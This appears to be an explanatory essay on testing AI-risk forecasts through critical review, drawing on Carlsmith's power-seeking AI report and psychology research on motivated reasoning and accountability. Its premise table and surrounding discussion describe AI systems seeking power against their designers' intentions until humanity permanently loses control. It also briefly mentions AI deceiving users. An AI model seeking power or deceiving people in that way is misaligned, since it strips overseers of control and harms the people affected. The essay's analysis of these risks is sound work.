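# Seeking feedback from sceptics and optimists to test conclusions about AI risk

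## What the practice is and why AI forecasters rely on it

People who forecast the effects of AI can check their reasoning by seeking feedback from sceptics and optimists. An author who has reached a conclusion about AI risk shows a draft to people who reject that conclusion, asks them where the argument fails, and records which objections changed the text or the estimate. This resembles peer review, except that the author chooses some reviewers because they disagree.

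One example is Joseph Carlsmith's long report on whether advanced AI systems might seek power and escape human control. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. By existential catastrophe he meant, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He announced the draft in April 2021 in a forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, and invited feedback. Open Philanthropy also asked a number of people for written reviews. David Thorstad, a philosopher, put the probability at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, put it above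 77%. By May 2022, Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10%.

### Motivated reasoning

If Carlsmith had reread his draft more carefully instead of sending it out, he might have caught slips, but rereading is a weak defence against motivated reasoning. In motivated reasoning, a person's wish for a certain conclusion affects which evidence they seek and how strictly they judge it.

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished two kinds of goal in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People with an accuracy goal want the right answer and tend to use the methods they think most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and tend to use the methods most likely to produce it. They still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can find enough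 evidence for it. But their search for evidence is biased, because they draw on only part of what they know and don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda called the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from two other psychologists.

Kunda described an experiment in which participants read an article about caffeine and disease. Some had a reason to dislike its findings, such as heavy caffeine consumers who read that caffeine made a disease more likely. These readers found the article less persuasive than others did, listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound. They still read it carefully enough to tell the strong parts of the method from the weak ones, but they marked all of it down a little. Kunda thought the evidence that wishes affect conclusions was quite strong, but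 she conceded that most of the evidence for her proposed mechanism, a biased search through memory, was indirect.

A long and thorough report can therefore still be biased. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people form beliefs about risk, says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that needs and goals influence slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to this. He also warns that people readily see this bias in their opponents but miss it in themselves.

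Both sides of the argument about AI have reasons to be biased. People who work on AI risk have careers and grants that make more sense if the risk is large. They have friends who share the worry, and those who have publicly predicted disaster would like not to have been wrong. Carlsmith acknowledged similar pressures on himself. He mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues, who were heavily weighted towards concern, and he had chosen to write the report and to work on existential risk professionally. He expected this to bias his thinking in ways he could not easily correct. Some of this bias comes from selection rather than motive. Someone who found the case for concern weak would probably have taken another job, so few colleagues are likely to call it weak.

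Money and loyalty can also influence the people an author might consult. A researcher who had worked at an academic centre funded by Open Philanthropy gave an example in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The researcher had once asked someone at Open Philanthropy what they believed on some question, and was frustrated when they declined to tell him because they did not want grantees to fit their opinions to the funder's. He thought that many people deferred to Open Philanthropy anyway, more out of respect for its thinking than hope of its money, and that others deferred to Yudkowsky in the same way. He also thought that both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

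The motives of the unworried are at least as strong. Some own shares in AI companies or draw salaries from them. Many enjoy the technology and have spent their working lives on it. Others dislike alarm as such and would be embarrassed to fall for a prophecy of doom. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, describes his own experience on this side in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read a book on the danger, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, before its publication in 2019, followed the argument, and carried on with his work. When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he later cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He thinks people who have built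 a career and an identity on doing good find it painful to suspect that their work may be destructive, and take comfort in reassuring arguments.

That is Bengio's own recollection, and a convert has reasons to describe his earlier self as someone who looked away. Bengio himself thinks biases probably still affect his judgement. People's wishes also don't always match their views. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes that he would really like to be convinced that there is no need to worry, and many worried researchers hope that AI will cure diseases. Interests can change, too. In November 2025 Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, which builds the kind of system he had written about, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. So someone's interests are a poor guide to the direction of their error, and finding out whether their argument is wrong requires reading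 it.

### Why distant forecasts need outside critics

A weather forecaster who predicts rain too often finds out within days. But Carlsmith's question will not be settled until 2070 unless a catastrophe happens first, and then nobody would be able to revise the estimate. Some parts of a forecast can be checked earlier. A 2020 Open Philanthropy report by Ajeya Cotra gave a median estimate of about 30 years until human-level AI. The researcher who replied to Yudkowsky defends the report's general method but agrees that its dates were too late. He says there has not been much evidence either way on the chance that AI ruins humanity. A forecaster can therefore have a checkable record on the speed of AI progress and almost none on the question that matters most to them.

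Humans have never dealt with machines more intellectually capable than themselves, as Bengio points out, so nobody can compile statistics on which arrangements are safe. He adds that AI researchers are used to running many controlled experiments before drawing a conclusion, but have to reason about AI risk more like social scientists.

The arguments also have many steps, and each rests on judgement. A common method is to split the path to catastrophe into premises and give each a premise probability, meaning its probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps hold. The product is the estimate. Suppose there are six premises and the author gives each one 61%:

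0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

If the author leans slightly towards alarm and writes 67% for each of the six probabilities, the product is about 9%. If the author leans the other way and writes 55%, it is below 3%. Hardly any reader would object to 67% or 55% on a single vague question about the future, yet the totals differ by a factor of more than three. Kunda found that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and a chain of judgement calls leaves a lot of room for justification.

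No single profession can check the whole chain either. When Open Philanthropy began to investigate such questions, its analysts had to learn about several fields knowing they would never be experts in any of them, and they spent a lot of their time getting comments from people who were.

### Why Open Philanthropy wrote its views down

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky, a co-founder and former head of Open Philanthropy, explains how those investigations started. The funder was basing large decisions about money and talent on a belief most people would find strange, that AI could set off explosive economic growth and scientific progress within decades and that this might make ours the most important century in history. He says the reasoning for this belief was spread across informal conversations, whiteboards and "Google Docs floating around", and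 "wasn't really in a form that a skeptic could look at and criticize." His colleagues had tried explaining and debating the view in conversation, but this failed because the hypothesis took too long even to set out.

The remedy was a programme called worldview investigations. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* quotes the programme's plan for 2019, which was to pick out debatable views that drove the funder's priorities, examine the arguments for and against them, and write these up so that outsiders could understand and criticise them. The plan's example was the view that there is a nontrivial chance by 2036 of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The work went more slowly than the staff had expected, and they dropped other AI questions to concentrate on this one. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* lists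 public reports on the computing power of the human brain, AI timelines, forecasting general AI from very little information, and the long history of economic growth. The team next studied the risks that such AI might pose, and Carlsmith's draft belongs to that stage.

It is less clear whether the critics were examining the writers' own beliefs or the funder's. Carlsmith presented his numbers as personal and unstable. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says that the funder has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree. Yudkowsky counters that estimates like Carlsmith's 5% and Cotra's 30 years controlled where the money went in practice, whatever individual employees said in discussion. The researcher who replied to him agreed that a 30-year median and about a 10% chance of ruin would be a fair summary of the organisation's beliefs in 2020,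 if one had to assign it any. But he thought these numbers made little difference to its grants for technical research, since people tend to act on the shorter timelines and higher risks anyway. If Yudkowsky is right, a critic who persuaded one writer to change a published estimate would also have influenced grants.

### Which critic for which conclusion

A sceptic doubts a premise of the case for catastrophe, for example that very capable AI is near or that it would seek power. An optimist expects powerful AI to arrive and thinks it will probably go well. Both may give catastrophe the same low probability, but they object to different parts of the argument. Before 2023, Bengio reasoned partly as a sceptic does. Human-level AI seemed so distant, and so unlike existing systems, that designing safeguards for it looked premature. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argues as an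 optimist might that if progress is gradual, people should notice AI systems going wrong well before the failures become catastrophic, and presumably won't press on with systems that keep failing. Carlsmith replies that warnings are sometimes not enough. For example, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change is still getting worse.

Worried reviewers, such as Yudkowsky, give AI catastrophe a substantial probability. Yudkowsky considers an estimate of 5% both reassuring and harmful. He compares people who make such estimates to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking steamship who announces, while others are shouting for the lifeboats, that the ship has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink as early as next week.

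Which of these critics an author needs depends on the author's conclusion. Someone who puts the risk at 80% should look first for sceptics and optimists, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should look for worried reviewers. Carlsmith needed both, because his 5% estimate struck some readers as wildly high and others as recklessly low. The practice relies on the effect seen in the caffeine experiment. Readers who dislike a conclusion check its support more strictly than its author is likely to. But the readers in that experiment also undervalued sound methods, so some of the faults a hostile reviewer reports won't be real. The author, who has motives too, must decide which ones are.

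### What the feedback is for

Authors ask for comments with at least three aims, and a consultation that serves one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most modest use of feedback is to catch errors. Carlsmith compares AI risk with climate change, and a footnote thanks Garfinkel and Karnofsky for suggesting ways in which the two differ. Such a comment improves the text but can leave his 5% risk estimate unchanged. Friendly experts are good at this, often better than opponents, because they know the literature and want the draft to succeed.

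Testing the conclusion demands more of the author, who has to be willing to change it. It helps to say beforehand what evidence would justify a change. Yudkowsky did so in his post, though his question concerned the past rather than a forecast. He had been criticising Open Philanthropy in private, felt guilty that nobody had had the chance to refute him, and asked insiders for contrary evidence. He would be moved by proof that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk of ruin had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT, but not by proof that the funder had tolerated dissenting talk. He wrote that he wanted to know if he was wrong, though he did not promise to be easy to convince.

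Authors may also seek feedback to make their work more persuasive to readers. In his plan for the worldview investigations, Karnofsky said it would be a major benefit if either the staff or people who disagreed with them changed their minds. Both hopes are reasonable, but they suit different documents. The technical reports gave critics something to examine, but most lay readers could not get through them or see how they fitted together. Karnofsky then wrote a series of blog posts, *The Most Important Century*, to set out the whole argument in one place. An author who wants to persuade will take a sceptic's objection as a sign that a paragraph is unclear, and will rewrite it. Sometimes that is the right response, but an author who responds to every objection this way makes the draft harder to argue with without testing the estimate.

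## Whether other people's criticism corrects biased reasoning

Showing a draft to opponents is worthwhile only if people see faults in other people's arguments that they miss in their own. Its value also depends on whether expecting criticism makes authors think harder or just defend their existing views. Psychologists have run experiments on both questions, mostly with logic puzzles and political opinions.

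### Making arguments and judging them

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and evaluating their arguments. Someone trying to win an argument benefits from looking for supporting points and can leave the objections to the other side, while a listener needs to check the argument to avoid being misled. If the theory is right, people should be one-sided and easily satisfied when they build an argument, and much more careful when they assess someone else's.

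Mercier and Sperber cite studies in which people had to defend their opinions on questions such as what causes failure at school. They gave rather superficial arguments and generally failed to anticipate objections. But people readily find objections to other people's claims. In a study of mock jurors, researchers presented each juror with a different verdict from the one the juror had reached, and nearly all the jurors could argue against it.

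One piece of evidence is that people have done much better in groups than alone on a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In a typical version, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and say which ones they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4. About 10% of people working alone get it right, but the figure reached 80% when people worked in groups.

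Mercier and Sperber think that deference to the cleverest member doesn't explain why groups reason better than individuals. Transcripts show that most participants changed their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong. In many group experiments, nobody had the right answer at the start, and the members pieced it together from answers that were each partly right. Extra effort doesn't explain the improvement either, since groups usually achieve less than their members could, and even large cash rewards mostly fail to improve people's reasoning.

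The psychologist Jonathan Evans accepted much of this evidence. But he objected, in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (Evans, 2011), that even if reasoning began as a tool for argument, humans came to use it for reflection and for weighing decisions. For an author testing a draft, how reasoning evolved matters less than whether the same person judges the same argument differently depending on whose they think it is. Group discussions can't show this, because each speaker brings different arguments.

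In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues had people unknowingly evaluate their own arguments. They asked 237 people online to answer five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and to write down a reason for each choice. Participants then saw each problem again with an answer and a reason that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answer. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had originally chosen a different answer, and presented their real answer and reason as the other person's.

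Afterwards, 53% of the participants said they had noticed the swap. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument and kept an answer they had never given. They rejected 66% of the arguments they had written for wrong answers, but only 41% of those for right ones. As a result, the share of this group with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

A second look at the problem might have been enough to produce that improvement, so the researchers ran another experiment with 174 people. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they did so. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, 141 people kept their first answer and 23 changed it, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. The researchers then presented participants' own arguments to them as someone else's. Those who didn't notice rejected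 58% of their own arguments, including 69% of the bad ones and 43% of the good ones. The share of this group with the right answer had fallen from 53% to 43% while they were writing their arguments, but it rose to 64% when they evaluated the same arguments as a stranger's.

The main results exclude the people who noticed the swap, who tended to be the better reasoners. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the others may not have paid much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Someone who has spent a year on a report would recognise its arguments at once. Participants also rejected more than 40% of their own sound arguments, so an author can't take a reviewer's rejection as proof of a fault.

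The participants were also reading an argument for a conclusion they believed they had rejected, and Trouche and colleagues think this matters a great deal. They cite earlier work in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and hardly distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones. So a reviewer who has never met the author but shares the author's view of AI may judge the author's arguments almost as leniently as the author does.

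Distrust of a critic may bias an author's judgement of the critic's arguments less than one would expect. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predicted that people put more effort into understanding the reasons of someone they respect, but that with equal effort they judge the reasons the same way whoever gives them. In a test, participants received equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their judgements. An author might therefore learn as much from a critic they distrust as from a friend if they read both with the same care, though this may be hard when the distrusted critic's comments are long.

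### Arguing against oneself

If people judge a conclusion more strictly when they disagree with it, an author might try to argue against their own conclusion without anyone else's help. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) thought that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments, with 150 participants, on how people take in new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They got some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair.

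This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which biased people already believe they are being objective. They have nothing new to do when told to be fair, but they can act on an instruction to consider the opposite. For example, an author who relies on a study showing that AI systems deceive their users can ask whether the same methods would have seemed adequate if the study had found no deception.

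Later experiments mostly support the technique, but the effects are modest. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested it on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have already seen. They gave experts an anchor in a realistic setting, and those who listed arguments against it were less affected. A second study found that the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive, which suggests that the arguments offset the anchor's influence without removing it.

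The results were less consistent in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, an experiment on how people rate potential suppliers. Among participants who had seen a high anchor, those who considered the opposite rated the supplier lower on cost (5.75 against 6.21) and gave a lower likelihood of using it again (68% against 74%). They also rated its service lower (5.09 against 5.30), but that difference could easily have arisen by chance.

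Listing objections to one's own conclusion takes an afternoon, and there is little reason to skip it. But the same person is still supplying both sides of the argument. Kunda suspected that people's wishes bias how they search their memory, and they draw their list of objections from that same memory. They also can't list objections that depend on facts they don't know. An economist's objection to a computer scientist's forecast, for example, may rest on facts the computer scientist has never heard.

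### Expecting to answer for one's views

Inviting reviewers can change an author's thinking before any comments arrive. Psychologists use the term accountability for the expectation of having to justify one's views to others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Julie Beck in an interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), that only carefully designed forms of accountability make people more self-critical and that most forms do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, he said, people need to respect the audience, not know its views and be free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

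In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. In half the conditions, participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and in the rest they did so afterwards.

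The researchers then scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who condemned capital punishment for only one reason scored 1. Someone who wanted the worst crimes punished by death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of how the competing considerations fit together. The average scores were as follows.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
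|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and did not know what their listener believed. They could not guess what would please the listener, so they seem to have looked for objections in advance. Average complexity rose by about half a point, to roughly halfway between the one-sided answer and the conflicted one.

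Participants who knew the listener's politics, and had written their thoughts first, shifted towards the listener's views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant more liberal views, they averaged 5.49 with a liberal listener and 4.37 with a conservative one, compared with 4.80 for those who expected to answer to nobody. Some of this shift may have been sincere, because it shrank when the researchers adjusted for the thoughts people had written down. The researchers suspected that participants had been trying to see the issue as the listener would. Tetlock told Beck about a less sincere kind, which he calls an elastic-band shift, in which people move towards the audience's view and return to their own when the audience leaves.

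Once people had committed themselves to a position, accountability had the opposite effect. They wrote simpler thoughts and concentrated on why they were right. Commitment made people defensive only when they also expected to answer to someone. Participants who had taken a position but expected to answer to nobody scored 1.64, about the same as those who had not yet taken one.

Authors usually seek feedback on a forecast by finishing a draft that includes a number, then sending it to well-known people whose opinions are already known. This is close to the arrangement that produced the most one-sided thinking in the experiment. Carlsmith's draft already contained his 5% estimate when he invited comments. He described the number as unstable, which may have made it easier to abandon, but the experiment did not test whether such a disclaimer helps.

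Authors can create some of the better conditions themselves. Another paper by Tetlock reports that people often criticise their own thinking when they learn, before seeing the evidence, that they will answer to an audience whose opinions they don't know. An author comes closer to this by arranging the review before starting the research, and letting someone else pick some of the readers, than by circulating a finished text. A mixed panel may have a similar effect, since no single position will please a sceptic, an optimist and a worried reviewer. Tetlock thinks that answering to several audiences should in principle encourage more complex thought, but that too many can cause paralysis.

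The audience also has to seem legitimate. According to a review that Beck quotes, people who sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence them may assert their views more forcefully or stop engaging with the task. This problem can often arise in arguments about AI, where a worried author may regard an optimist as a mouthpiece for the industry, and the optimist may think the author belongs to a doomsday cult. If either is convinced that the other is illegitimate, exchanging comments could leave both more certain of their views.

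The wider evidence on whether accountability makes thinking more accurate, rather than just more complex, is mixed. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, lists studies in which accountability improved people's calibration, meaning how well their probabilities match how often the events happen. In other studies it made people keep spending money on failing projects, or left them more easily persuaded by plausible but faulty reasoning. Professionals can benefit from accountability. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes work in which it made accountants rely less on rules of thumb in financial judgements.

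More recent research has added to the doubts. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* held participants accountable for their reasoning or for their results, and neither kind of accountability significantly affected their moral judgements. It cites an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that accountability alone does not strongly motivate better performance. One possible explanation for the mixed results, from *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, is that accountability reduces bias only if people feel accountable before they start, and only if the bias came from overlooking available information or not attending to how they were deciding. Expecting criticism may therefore help an author remember a relevant study they had forgotten, but it can't show how quickly AI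 systems will improve if nobody yet knows.

### Asking a friend to play the sceptic

Real opponents are busy and sometimes rude, so authors are tempted to ask a colleague who agrees with them to play devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which the experimenters assigned a member to argue for it. Sincere dissenters led people to produce more solutions to a problem, and more original ones, than assigned dissenters did, even when the assigned dissenters happened to believe what they were saying.

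That study measured the ideas people produced, and an original idea about AI may be wrong. Still, it makes sense that a role-player would have less effect, because listeners know the person is playing a part and needn't wonder why someone intelligent believes the objection.

Experiments on argument suggest that colleagues who share the author's conclusion are more useful for raising objections than for judging the author's replies. Most people can find objections to a claim that is not their own when asked, so such a colleague can probably produce a respectable list. But people are lenient towards arguments for conclusions they share, so the colleague will tend to accept a mediocre reply. Someone who really thinks the risk is negligible will look for flaws in the same reply. Like-minded colleagues can therefore help to remove obvious mistakes before a draft goes to sceptics, but they shouldn't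 decide whether the author has answered the sceptics' objections.

### What like-minded groups and expert reviewers miss

When people who already agree discuss a subject, they often end up with a more extreme version of their opinion, an effect known as group polarisation. Mercier and Sperber explain it by the arguments people hear. Each member has reasons for the shared view and nobody has a motive to attack them, so everyone leaves with more reasons. Five people who are worried about AI, each for a different reason, can talk one another into a higher estimate of the risk without anyone having learned that an objection was mistaken. A company's staff can likewise talk one another into a lower estimate by sharing reasons for calm.

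Mercier and Sperber stress that group polarization happens in artificial settings, where people have to debate although they already agree. Committees and internal review meetings are like that. When the members of a group disagree, discussion often draws them closer together. That improves their forecast only if the truth lies between their views. If the most worried member is right, compromise makes the group's estimate worse.

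Even qualified and independent reviewers overlook a great deal. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper accepted by the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, added weaknesses in eight areas and sent it to reviewers. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers did not help them find more, and neither did asking them to sign their reports.

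Sara Schroter and colleagues reported a larger test in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008). They sent 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major errors, and trained some of them between papers. The average reviewer found 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3 in the last, and training made little difference.

These results suggest how many readers a draft might need. Suppose each reviewer has a 25% chance of spotting a given error, and that reviewers miss errors independently of one another. The chance that all five members of a panel overlook it is

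0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24, or about 24%.

With ten reviewers it falls to about 6%. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because some errors are harder to see than others and people with similar training tend to miss the same ones. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence agencies, warn that peer reviewers can fail to catch errors because they are too alike in outlook or because dogmatic superiors have intimidated them. Ten reviewers who all learned about AI from the same few books may be worth only three or four independent ones, and their failure to object to a premise is weak evidence that it is sound.

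### Forecasts without an answer key

In the studies where criticism most clearly improved people's answers, the problems had correct solutions. Once one group member understood the card puzzle, they could prove the answer to the others. Mercier and Sperber note that groups get very mixed results on other kinds of task. The errors in the medical manuscripts were also real errors, because the researchers had inserted them.

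Parts of a report on AI risk resemble the laboratory problems. A reviewer can show that the author multiplied the probabilities wrongly, that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, or that a cited experiment found something else. The laboratory results should carry over fairly well to these parts, and the author can check such comments in minutes.

If Carlsmith gives a premise a probability of 40% and a reviewer gives it 10%, neither can prove the other wrong. The participants who unknowingly reviewed their own arguments were stricter when they thought the arguments were a stranger's, and they were also better at telling good arguments from bad. With a forecast for 2070, anyone can see that a reviewer is strict, but it is much harder to tell whether the reviewer has rejected the right claims.

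The findings about social pressure probably transfer better to AI risk. Whether capital punishment is right can't be checked against a known answer either, and people still adjusted their views to suit a known audience or became more entrenched after taking a position. Both may be easier with forecasts about distant events, since no result will arrive to show that an author was wrong to give in to a critic or to ignore one. Considering the opposite may also transfer, because one of the original experiments used evidence on social issues. But the researchers measured bias, and someone can become less biased without their forecast becoming accurate.

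Scoring forecasters on their results is one possible way around this difficulty, but Tetlock and Mellers list common objections to it, and several apply especially to AI catastrophe. A warning may look mistaken because it led people to prevent the disaster. It is also hard to say when a forecast has failed if the event might still happen a few years after the stated date. And forecasters can defend exaggerating a risk by arguing that underestimating it would have been far worse. Advocates of scoring reply that rough measures are much better than none.

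Until outcomes are known, readers can hold authors accountable only for how they reached their conclusions. Tetlock and Mellers report a common worry that this kind of accountability can become a ritual, with analysts working to persuade superiors of their rigour instead of trying to understand the world. The same can happen with a report on AI risk, because a long list of reviewers in the acknowledgements will impress readers even if none of the reviewers' comments changed a number.

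## Preparing the draft and the questions for reviewers

To correct an estimate, a reviewer has to find the step that produced it. If a long report presents a lot of evidence without showing which of it mattered to the conclusion, a critic can refute ten paragraphs without changing the estimate.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a guide to avoiding this, *Reasoning Transparency* (2017). He starts from the idea that readers of any analysis want to know how far to change their views because of it. That depends on how sure the author is of each claim, what shortcuts they took and what could change their mind. He thinks researchers often say too little in scientific papers about how confident they are, and sometimes cite an entire book for one claim without a page number.

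He makes three main recommendations. Authors should open with a summary of their conclusions, linked to the sections that argue for them. They should say which considerations matter most. He admits he failed to do this in a report on carbohydrates and obesity, where readers couldn't tell that randomised trials had played the largest part in his conclusion. Authors should also state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

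The kinds of support Muehlhauser lists range from a careful reading of studies the author is qualified to judge to a source the author has forgotten but remembers trusting. Weak support is acceptable if the author admits it is weak. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser prefaced one claim with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" and told readers that his cost estimates came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. A critic who reads that knows not to spend long checking the cost estimates.

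It also helps to describe the order in which the reasoning happened. Muehlhauser published a table that compared animal species on four factors, next to his probabilities that each species is conscious. He told readers that he had started with intuitive probabilities, then asked himself what seemed to be influencing them, and filled in the table last. Without that explanation, readers might have assumed that he had calculated the probabilities from the factors. Authors can also work backwards when forecasting AI, by choosing premise probabilities that multiply to a total they already believed. If they say so, reviewers will know that refuting one premise may not change the authors' minds.

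All this takes time. Muehlhauser's extreme example is a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell that supports nearly every substantive claim and has 125 endnotes. He thinks most authors shouldn't go that far.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith organised his report around six premises and gave each a probability. In plain words, they are as follows.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
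|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to use | 40% | 21% |
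| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

With the argument in this form, critics can see how much their objections would change the total. A sceptic who halves any one of the six probabilities halves the total, but a worried reviewer has fewer ways to raise it much. Raising the sixth premise to certainty would add only about a quarter of a percentage point, while raising the third to certainty would bring the total to about 13%.

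Carlsmith also explained why he thinks the premises might be false. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised programs might be able to do the work, so that nobody would need a system that plans and understands power. He gives the fourth a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects smaller failures to warn people and because companies would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. Reviewers who disagree can say which possibilities he has overrated or left out.

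He acknowledged the weaker numbers. He said that he had not thought very much about the 95%, and that the 65% for the first premise was his own forecast, based on other Open Philanthropy investigations and on expert opinion that he did not discuss in the report. He invited readers with different forecasts to substitute their own.

An author should also say what a number leaves out. Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power against their designers' intentions, so it excludes people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things. It also leaves out cases that break one of the premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. A commenter on his forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, asked him to estimate the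 total risk from AI as well, because an author can make a risk look small by defining it narrowly.

Carlsmith then tried optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises, and the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, so a reviewer who argues for 8% is hardly disagreeing with him.

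Another commenter on the forum post asked Carlsmith what evidence would persuade him that the risk was higher. He said he would raise his estimate if the considerations he had counted against the risk turned out not to apply. He would also raise it if a body of experts as established as climate scientists, with models as good as theirs, agreed on a higher figure, or if people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead gave a probability above 5%.

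The last two conditions are hard to meet, since no such experts or forecasters exist for this question. He also gave this answer after publishing the draft. It is better to write the answer down before any comments arrive, because afterwards an author can easily decide that the objections received were never the important kind. For example, an author with Carlsmith's numbers might write that good evidence of governments withdrawing dangerous technologies after early accidents would reduce the fourth premise from 65% to 40%. The total would then fall from about 5% to about 3%. If a reviewer supplies that evidence and the author doesn't lower the number, the author would need to explain why.

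### What Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers

Reviewers received a form with 20 questions to answer after reading the report. The answers that one reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) show the form's strengths and weaknesses.

A colleague of Carlsmith's collected the answers. Reviewers knew that the colleague would normally pass these on to Carlsmith, but they could email the colleague separately with anything they wanted to keep private. This let them make blunt criticisms without addressing them to Carlsmith. It offered less protection to anyone worried about offending Open Philanthropy, since the colleague worked there too. Carlsmith was available for questions by email or phone. That helps reviewers who are confused by a definition, but it also lets the author argue them out of an objection before they write it down.

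The instructions used a choice between bets to explain what a rough probability means. Someone thinks an event is less than 10% likely if they would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die shows a 1 than win it when the event happens. Reviewers could give short answers.

Reviewers were first asked to say whether the project made sense to them, summarise the argument, and say whether the report was clear, reasonable and convincing. A summary in the reviewer's own words can reveal a misunderstanding that would make their later probabilities meaningless. Aschenbrenner, however, wrote only that the argument was clear and generally well laid out.

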